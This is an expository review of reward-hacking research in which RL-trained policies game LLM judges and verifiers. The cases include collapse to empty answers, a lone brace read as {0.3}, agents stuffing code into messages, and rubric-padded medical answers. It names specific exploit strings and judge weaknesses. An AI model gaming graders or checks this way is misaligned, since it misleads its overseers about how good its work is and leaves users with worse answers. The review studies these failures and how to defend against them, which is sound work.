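Li and colleagues also trained policies, which tests whether a policy finds such answers without help. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and the judge was Qwen3-30B. Each run used GRPO on 500 problems and produced 8,000 answers over 500 steps. They did ten runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K, then repeated them with a judge they had retrained to reject their strings. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers.

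| Dataset and judge | Collapsed runs | Mean wrong answers accepted | Median | Answers actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original judge | 5 of 10 | 655 | 168 | 15.4% |
| MATH, retrained judge | 0 of 10 | 42 | 40 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K, original judge | 3 of 10 | 665 | 86 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K, retrained judge | 0 of 10 | 27 | 17 | 12.8% |

The last column comes from a rule that searches the text for the reference answer or compares numbers. The rule is lenient because a wrong solution can contain the right number by chance. The researchers use it only to show the direction of the change.

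Of the 13,190 wrong answers the original judge accepted, 88% were completely empty. In one MATH run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for the first 150 training steps. Its answers then shortened quickly, and at step 167 it was repeating "AuthProvider", a fragment of computer code. By step 170 it was writing nothing, and the judge kept accepting its answers. The retrained judge accepted 74 empty answers across its 20 runs, down from 11,594.

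Short answers alone don't prove reward hacking, because training can also break down for other reasons. In two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge, the policy's answers still averaged fewer than 30 words near the end. One GSM8K run ended with answers of zero words, although the judge had accepted only 68 wrong answers in the whole run.

The policy's ability also mattered. When Li and colleagues used a policy with 7 billion parameters and the original judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 accepted wrong answers, all below the threshold for a collapse. A stronger policy can earn more reward with correct answers, which fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that exploitation appeared only on hard prompts. But the policy that collapsed into "Thought Process:" also had 7 billion parameters, so policies of this size can still collapse.

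### Judges whose static tests gave the wrong answer

The static test poorly predicted how two of the specialized judges would perform in training. General-Verifier accepted the strings on less than 4% of problems in every dataset, which made it look like one of the safest judges. When Li and colleagues used it as the training judge, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 answers in each run were wrong but accepted. Many of these broke off before reaching a final answer. General-Verifier reasons before giving its verdict, and in that reasoning it made up the missing answer and then accepted it. The static test could not reveal this flaw because its strings were at most seven tokens long.

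Even the low static figure is in doubt, because Zhao and colleagues had found that General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 55.2% of MATH problems, while Li and colleagues recorded no false positives on MATH with the same ten strings. The two teams may have prompted the judge or read its verdicts differently.

By contrast, training against Omni-Judge, another specialized model, did not lead to a collapse, even though the strings fooled it on more than 96% of problems in each of the three mathematics datasets. Most of the strings that worked imitated the hidden markers that separate turns in a chat. The small policy never wrote those markers, and Omni-Judge rejected the empty and wrong answers it did write.

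### How far retraining generalizes

The retrained judges learned from 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were the strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, or plausible solutions containing the strings. Li and colleagues then tested the judges on strings that had fooled other families of models. The share of problems on which these strings fooled Qwen3-30B fell from 98.3% to 0.4%.

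The same method failed on Omni-Judge, where the share was 30.4% before retraining and 32.3% after, because its training strings were mostly of two kinds and included few examples of the others. When the researchers sorted the strings into nine kinds and gave each kind equal weight, the share fell to 10.0%. The variety of strings mattered more than their number. Ten strings spread across the nine kinds brought the share down to 4.0%, but with 50 strings, 41 of them from two kinds, it rose to 99.9%.

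Another search produced 3,954 more strings, which fooled the retrained Qwen3-30B on 10.3% of problems and the better version of Omni-Judge on 12.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because a larger collection is more likely to include a string that works. But they show that a judge can do almost perfectly on one test of new strings and still be fooled by strings from another search.

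### An agent that sent code instead of an answer

In a case at Meta, the exploit became more elaborate as training went on, so a monitor that looks for shrinking answers would have missed it. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software. The agent works in a simulated phone with apps such as email, contacts and calendars, and acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to the apps. A verifier checks every call that changes something against a reference list of actions. Exact rules check details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language-model judge compares free text, such as the wording of a message.

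The researchers used this verifier as the reward for training an agent. In search tasks, the agent looks something up and sends the user one message with the result, so the reward depended heavily on how the judge graded that message. The agent learned to fill it with increasingly complex code until the judge passed it. In one published example, the task was to find the contact the user had the most calendar events with. The agent announced a result in its message, then gave long, tangled template code for counting events and never named anyone.

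Froger and colleagues think the code overwhelmed the judge. They had the judge also check the style of the message, using the same style check for every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They don't report how often the exploit succeeded or how long the later experiments ran. A style check suits this case because no user wants raw code in reply to a question about their calendar, but it would do little against a wrong answer in normal prose.

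The researchers also compared the verifier with human labels on 450 attempts at the benchmark's tasks. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted were real successes. When a judge received all the actions and criteria in a single prompt, only 53% of the attempts it accepted were successes. The design clearly helps, but the 450 attempts came from various models running the benchmark, not from an agent trained to satisfy this verifier.

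## A mathematics verifier that became more accurate and easier to exploit

Li and colleagues made a judge harder to fool by retraining it on the strings that had fooled it. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained a judge on ordinary answers only. It became better at recognizing correct answers, but a policy trained against it learned to earn rewards with a single brace or a string of random characters. A later version of the paper, *From Accuracy to Robustness*, adds training runs and rescores some results.

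### Correct answers that rules reject

The researchers wanted a model as the judge because rule-based verifiers reject many correct answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from models of different strengths, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer agreed with the reference. Two people labelled 200 of the answers as a check, and GPT-4o's labels closely matched theirs (kappa of 0.93).

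A verifier's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers it accepts. On answers from a strong reasoning model, three popular rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more, but their recall was lower. The simplest, which mostly compares strings, rejected 14% of correct answers on average. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, rejected 7% to 8%. In one case, the reference answer was π/4 and the rules rejected 45°, although the question asked for an angle.

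The rule-based checkers accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, probably because the problems that only those models solve tend to have complicated answers. Rules may therefore reject more correct answers as the model being trained improves. The datasets were also an easy test, because their answers are short and most of their creators had chosen problems that rules could check. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, the best of the three checkers accepted only 58% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most in training when answers are hard to check.

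### A judge for the rejected answers

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods. Rules check each answer first, and an answer that passes gets the reward immediately. The judge sees only the answers that the rules reject and can overturn the rejection. If the rules accept a share *r* of correct answers, and the judge accepts a share *j* of the correct answers that the rules reject, the recall of this hybrid verifier is

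$$r + (1 - r)\,j$$

On DeepScaleR, the dataset used for the main training runs, the rules accepted 93.5% of correct answers and an untrained judge recovered 50% of the rest, so the hybrid's recall was about 96.8%. The hybrid also saves computation because the judge has fewer answers to check.

The rules don't protect against nonsense, however. They reject a lone brace, but the hybrid then passes it to the judge, whose verdict decides the reward. The hybrid's false-positive rate on such answers is therefore the same as the judge's.

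The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained using GRPO with eight answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration and no KL penalty. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier. In the revised paper, the policy averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with rules alone and 57.3% when trained with the hybrid.

To look for reward hacking, the researchers sampled answers to 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint and rescored them with GPT-4o instead of the small judge, calling the result the oracle reward. With the untrained judge, the training reward stayed close to the oracle reward throughout. When the benchmarks were scored by GPT-4o instead of by rules, the hybrid still led, by 60.4% to 58.4% in the first version of the paper, so the improvement was not due only to answer format.

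### Fine-tuning the judge

The untrained judge still missed half of the correct answers it was supposed to recover, and it tended to overthink simple comparisons. To fix this, the researchers used a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate eight answers to each of 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The small judge then wrote several verdicts, with its reasoning, and the researchers kept those that agreed with GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 of these examples.

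The fine-tuned judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, did better on the static test. Among answers that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

The possible benefit in training was smaller than these figures suggest. On DeepScaleR, the judge's recall rose from 50% to 58%, while its precision on the rejected answers fell from 70% to 69%. The gain in the judge's recall raised the hybrid's recall from 96.8% to 97.3%, which means it accepted about one more of every 200 correct answers.

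### The training reward leaves the oracle behind

Training with the fine-tuned judge looked normal for about 450 iterations, during which the policy generated some 3.7 million answers. The training reward then surged without a similar rise in the oracle reward, which fell steeply toward the end of the run. Benchmark accuracy also dropped, and training eventually collapsed.

Most of the exploits were single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long strings of gibberish. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the policy used each. In two published examples, the judge's written reasoning shows how it came to accept the exploit.

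In one case, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy answered with only an opening brace. The judge treated this as the set {0.3}, copying the missing number from the reference answer, and accepted it on the grounds that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. General-Verifier made a similar mistake with unfinished solutions in Li and colleagues' runs.

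In the other example, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy wrote random characters. The judge copied those characters at the start of its reasoning, stopped before comparing the two answers, and marked them equivalent.

The damage looked small in the first version of the paper. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged 58.1% across six benchmarks, against 58.3% for the policy trained with the untrained judge. In the revision, the averages are 55.6% and 57.3%. Most of the change in the gap probably comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems. The first version scored one attempt at each problem, while the revision averages 32. On that single attempt, the hacked run got 31 problems right and the other run 28, and the three extra problems added 1.25 points to the hacked run's six-benchmark average.

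Both versions also report the best checkpoint from each run, which may come from before the collapse. A developer who kept the last checkpoint would have had a worse model than the one reported in the table.

### The same judge on other data

The revised paper repeats the experiment on Skywork-OR1, a harder mathematics dataset, and on WebInstruct-Verified. The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B, and the fine-tuned judge was the same. The comparison judge in these two experiments was General-Verifier, not the untrained model. The table gives benchmark accuracy after training:

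| Training data | Rules only | Rules and fine-tuned judge | Rules and comparison judge | Divergence with fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0% | 55.6% | 57.3% | About iteration 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% | About iteration 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4% | 35.9% | 45.0% | About iteration 200 |

The first two rows average six mathematics benchmarks. The last row uses GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, on which the policy scored 36.4% before training. With the fine-tuned judge, the gap between the training and oracle rewards reached about 0.2, and the policy ended up one question below its starting score. It gained ten questions when trained with rules alone and seventeen when trained with General-Verifier.

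Reward hacking of this judge therefore did not depend on one dataset. The replications are weaker evidence about other policies, because all three used the same one. Each cell in the table also comes from a single run, and Li and colleagues found that identical settings could produce a collapse in some runs and not in others.

General-Verifier's success here also contrasts with its collapse in all five runs by Li and colleagues. Their policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, whereas Qwen2.5-7B could solve many of its training problems. Combining the verifier with rules may also have helped. The rules do not block nonsense, but they reliably reward most correct answers, which makes solving the problems more competitive with exploiting the verifier.

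### Probing the verifiers with nonsense

After finding the exploits, Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers on 13 kinds of bad answer. Besides symbols and gibberish, these included fake system notices, repeated phrases and bare claims of correctness. They submitted one answer of each kind for 471 DeepScaleR problems. The table gives false-positive rates for some of the verifiers:

| Verifier | Symbols | Gibberish | Average of all 13 |
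|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge (1.5B) | 23.6% | 20.8% | 12.3% |
| Fine-tuned judge (1.5B) | 29.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 5.9% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning raised the judge's false-positive rate on 11 of the 13 kinds. The largest increase was for fake system notices, from 1.7% to 32.5%, but the policy did not noticeably use them. The rate for gibberish, which the policy did use, fell by half. The increase for symbols was modest, but that figure is an average over six symbols and could hide a larger increase for the brace.

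A developer therefore could not have used the probe to predict which exploit would appear. The untrained judge also had a high false-positive rate on the probe, although no policy had exploited that judge in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and they warn against treating it as safe. Chance could also explain the result, because they report only one training run with that judge.

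All the judges in the training runs had at most 3 billion parameters. Larger judges generally did better in the probe, but models specialized in mathematics did worse than general models of the same size at 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted ten times as many bad answers as its general counterpart. Skill at mathematics evidently does not guarantee that a judge will detect a missing answer.

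### Why ordinary training might have opened the holes

Huang and colleagues show that the fine-tuned judge was more vulnerable, but not why. One possible explanation is that the answers in its training data came from a capable model making real attempts, so the judge had little or no practice at rejecting a brace or random text. Fine-tuning also changes a model's behaviour on inputs outside the training data. If it made the judge worse at rejecting nonsense, neither the training examples nor the static test would have revealed this.

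The training examples may also have made the judge too lenient about notation. To accept correct answers that rules reject, a judge must learn that 45° can equal π/4 and that extra symbols often don't matter. The judge seems to have overapplied this when it read a brace as {0.3}. The fine-tuning was also meant to shorten the judge's reasoning, and in the gibberish example the reasoning ended before any comparison. These explanations fit the two published examples, but the paper doesn't test them.

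Ordinary training doesn't always have this effect. It accounted for most of the improvement in the judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained. Their training data included 160,000 ordinary examples. The fine-tuned judge was trained on 20,000, which covered only 1,000 problems and used answers from a single model, so the lack of variety may have mattered more than the absence of nonsense examples.

The two judges had different prompts, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The untrained judge was given only the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and was told to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned judge was also given the question, but not that instruction. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, removing the question prevented most cases in which judges accepted nonsense answers in mathematics, so some of the fine-tuned judge's weakness could come from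 its prompt.

In 2026, Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained judge in one of three. This supports the finding that the more accurate judge was easier to exploit. But each judge again had its own prompt, so the rerun doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the prompt. Running each judge with both prompts would separate them.

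### A verifier that gives its verdict directly

xVerify did best of the verifiers in the probe. It outputs a verdict of correct or incorrect without reasoning first, so Huang and colleagues call it discriminative, although it is still a language model that writes its verdict as text. In the revised paper, they put the 3-billion-parameter version into the hybrid and repeated the DeepScaleR run.

The policy did not hack it. At iteration 550, the training reward was 0.5555 and the oracle reward 0.5527, and the gap did not exceed 0.004 at any reported checkpoint. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, slightly above the 20.4% from the best checkpoint with the untrained judge. The reported checkpoints end only 100 iterations after the fine-tuned judge's reward had diverged, so a later exploit remains possible.

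Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers over generative ones, partly because a misleading answer can steer a generative judge's reasoning. The brace example fits this account, since the judge reasoned its way to the set {0.3}. They also propose that training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of the text, whereas a model trained to write whole explanations may pick up misleading cues from style.

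The comparison can't establish either reason, because xVerify differed from the fine-tuned judge in much more than its output. It had twice as many parameters and much more varied training data. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 43,204 examples, which began with answers from 15 language models on 17 datasets of multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o labelled each answer twice, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. The researchers then varied the format of the answers, using more than 1,000 patterns for the final statement alone. xVerify's prompt also tells it to mark unclear answers as incorrect.

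Other results suggest that skipping the reasoning is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. In the run by Zhao and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge that accepted "Thought Process:", even though that judge gave its YES or NO under a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. In the probe by Huang and colleagues, several generative judges had low false-positive rates, including Qwen2.5-14B at 2.2% and Qwen2.5-72B at 1.2%. A fairer test would train two verifiers from the same model on the same answers, one with reasoning and one without, and then train policies against both.

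## Checklists that reward coverage over quality

A judge using a rubric makes many small decisions, whereas the mathematics verifiers only had to decide whether an answer agreed with a reference. Reward hacking can then occur because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They found that a stronger judge greatly reduced the first, but the policy trained against that judge still wrote answers that other strong judges rated as worse when they no longer saw the rubric.

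### Training against a weak and a strong judge

The reward is the usual weighted sum of the judge's verdicts, divided by the total weight and extended to criteria that describe faults:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *g<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds that criterion *k* holds and 0 otherwise. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, and an answer earns that criterion's points by avoiding the fault.

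Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives a weight of 5 to naming the warning signs, 3 to advice on fluids and −2 to recommending aspirin. An answer that names the warning signs, omits fluids and doesn't recommend aspirin earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Adding a sentence of advice on fluids raises the reward to 1.0. A false statement about the dose of another medicine doesn't lower the reward, because no criterion covers it.

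Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection that language models helped write. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. The settings were otherwise the same.

A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, independently graded the same answers using the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects.

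The researchers also compared the models with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. So a disagreement between the panel and GPT-OSS-120B doesn't necessarily mean that the training judge is wrong.

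### How much of the new credit was wrong

To measure judge error during training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

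*N* is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejected it. If the policy gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with a weight of 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because the whole panel had to reject a criterion for it to count.

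A rising rate can mean the judge is making more errors or the policy is making fewer real improvements. If real improvement stops, most new credit will be erroneous even when the number of errors stays constant. Other measures show that errors by the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, mattered. It gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training score kept rising.

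Larger policies exploited the weak judge too. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned higher scores from the panel than the smaller policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

HealthBench provided a further check, with different rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then declined to 27.7% by step 450. The published scores imply that it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports 25%. The policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. Training against the weak judge therefore still improved the policy on this benchmark, but continuing past step 200 made it worse.

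### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 incorrect credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. There were three main kinds of error, in similar proportions:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In one case, the criterion required an explanation of at least three distinct items, and the judge accepted several examples without checking for the explanations.
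- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge filled in something the answer had left out. One answer made a recommendation but didn't explain why it was necessary, as the criterion required.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepted the right topic or a related idea in place of the required claim. One criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A judge making this error might accept a general remark about changes in the blood.

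Under the grading instructions, the judge had to reject a criterion if the answer missed any part of it, but this instruction alone didn't prevent the first kind of error. Both training judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, though the stronger judge made them less often. These proportions barely changed during training.

These errors are harder to block than an opening brace or "Thought Process:", because the answers contain relevant material and the judge gets the details wrong. The policy also doesn't have to claim that it has met the rubric, a trick other policies have learned.

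### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes ten answers to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric and without it:

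$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

Those answers make a good target because they score well from the start. In the medical run with the weak judge, the untrained policy earned 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric. Without the rubric, its score never exceeded 0.38 during training.

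In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no warning. However, choosing a checkpoint by the gap brought only a modest benefit in the medical runs with the weak judge. Across the three policy sizes, choosing by the training score lost 0.45% to 1.81% of the panel's reward, compared with at most 0.13% for the gap.

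The signal also depends on the rubric. If the rubric rewards poor answers, the gap will close as the policy learns to write them.

### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for faults in the rubric by testing the medical policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B. They had the three-model panel compare its answers with those of the starting policy on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it did not. The preference switched from the trained policy to the starting policy on 70% of the prompts where neither comparison was a tie.

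The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Overall ratings fell less with the stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. But even the science policy trained against the stronger judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting point.

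### Why mentioning more earns more

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require an answer to be free of errors or to avoid something carried 8.6%.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints an example from the same collection, a rubric with 16 criteria for a question that one sentence could answer. The prompt asks for the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury in toddlers. Two of the criteria reward a brief, focused answer, but others reward the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and the use of two synonyms for the injury at least twice each.

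In the medical run with the strong judge, the policy made its largest gains on criteria that take little effort to satisfy:

| What the criterion rewards | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentioning a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Listing items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
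| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoiding unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Over the same run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked each prompt across checkpoints. Meeting more of the criteria that reward content correlated with longer answers (0.53), more claims (0.44) and, less strongly, more incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01).

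The policy may therefore have been no less accurate per claim. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with 30 contains three. The longer answer is still worse for a patient, who may act on any of the errors.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the incentive more directly than these correlations, which don't prove that the rubrics caused the change. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again with a standard rubric reward. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

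The paper attributes the problem to adding up scores on separate criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing a crucial decision by collecting easier points. After training on such a reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the answer suits the patient. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the answer not bury its advice on where to seek care.

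The researchers then grouped the training criteria without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost score. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main problem in this case. A fuller version of the method, which also denies credit for a group if the answer commits a specified fault, raised the score to 36.8, above the earlier 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's score.

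### Whether judges without a rubric are a fair check

Judges that don't see the rubric have biases too. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, their instructions favoured short answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities they rated. The rating for factual correctness depended on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four, so a longer answer with the same error rate would get a lower rating. Judges also had to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response.

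Those preferences are sensible for medical advice, but they are choices, and some of the 78.4% must reflect them. No humans compared the full answers. The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the panel preferred the starting policy on 57% of the prompts without a tie and rated it only 0.24 points higher overall on average.

The drop in scores on the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is harder to attribute to a judge's bias. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both sets of criteria, and the two scores moved in opposite directions. A general bias against long answers would not easily produce that pattern.

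But the same paper gives good reason to distrust a single judge without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6%. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely, at 1.2% and 90.3%. In writing, both preferred the trained model nearly every time. The evidence that rubric training makes answers worse is therefore strongest in medicine, and it may not apply to tasks where readers want more detail.

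Changing the reward can also show whether completeness makes these losses unavoidable. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on RubricHub's medical prompts with two rewards. One was ordinary rubric coverage. The other was a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, where precision is the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. With equal weights, an answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while one with 0.7 on both scores 0.7.

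GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the policy trained on coverage alone to its starting point in only 10.6% of comparisons. The policy trained on both coverage and precision won 68.0% and still covered a similar share of the rubric, so much of what the first policy added was evidently unnecessary for meeting the rubric. Some of the improvement was to be expected, because the judge used instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues that favor the same qualities as the precision term. Ryu and colleagues report that the second policy was also preferred to its starting point under other instructions.

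### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues, a team that also includes Scale AI researchers, tried to make a fixed rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step but always keeps at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

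The idea is to make a trick that satisfies one criterion a less reliable source of reward. Suppose two answers are each 10 points ahead of their group's average, one because of a single criterion and the other because of ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 5 points. But the first lead is always either 0 or 10, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.6. In general, when each criterion's removal is independent, the variance is

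$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where *f* is the dropout rate and δ<sub>*k*</sub> is the difference between the answer's result on criterion *k* and the group's average. Policies therefore get a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy's answers to prompts outside the training set, from HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. Without dropout, the largest medical policy reached its highest score from Claude around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. By the end of training, every answer from the largest science policy ran into the length limit. The table gives Claude's scores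 for the largest models:

| Subject and dropout rate | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly credited by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science, 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

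Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The best checkpoint from the run without dropout was usually better than the policies dropout produced late in training. Finding that checkpoint requires regular grading by a stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't afford that grading.

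The medical gains may be partly chance. The 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 23.2% late in training without dropout and 26.2% with a dropout rate of 50%, the largest medical gain in the paper's main comparison. A second run at that rate averaged 23.1%, no better than without dropout. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing, but they also come from single runs. Dropping too many criteria also hurts performance. At a rate of 60%, the largest medical policy averaged 27.7%, below the run without dropout.

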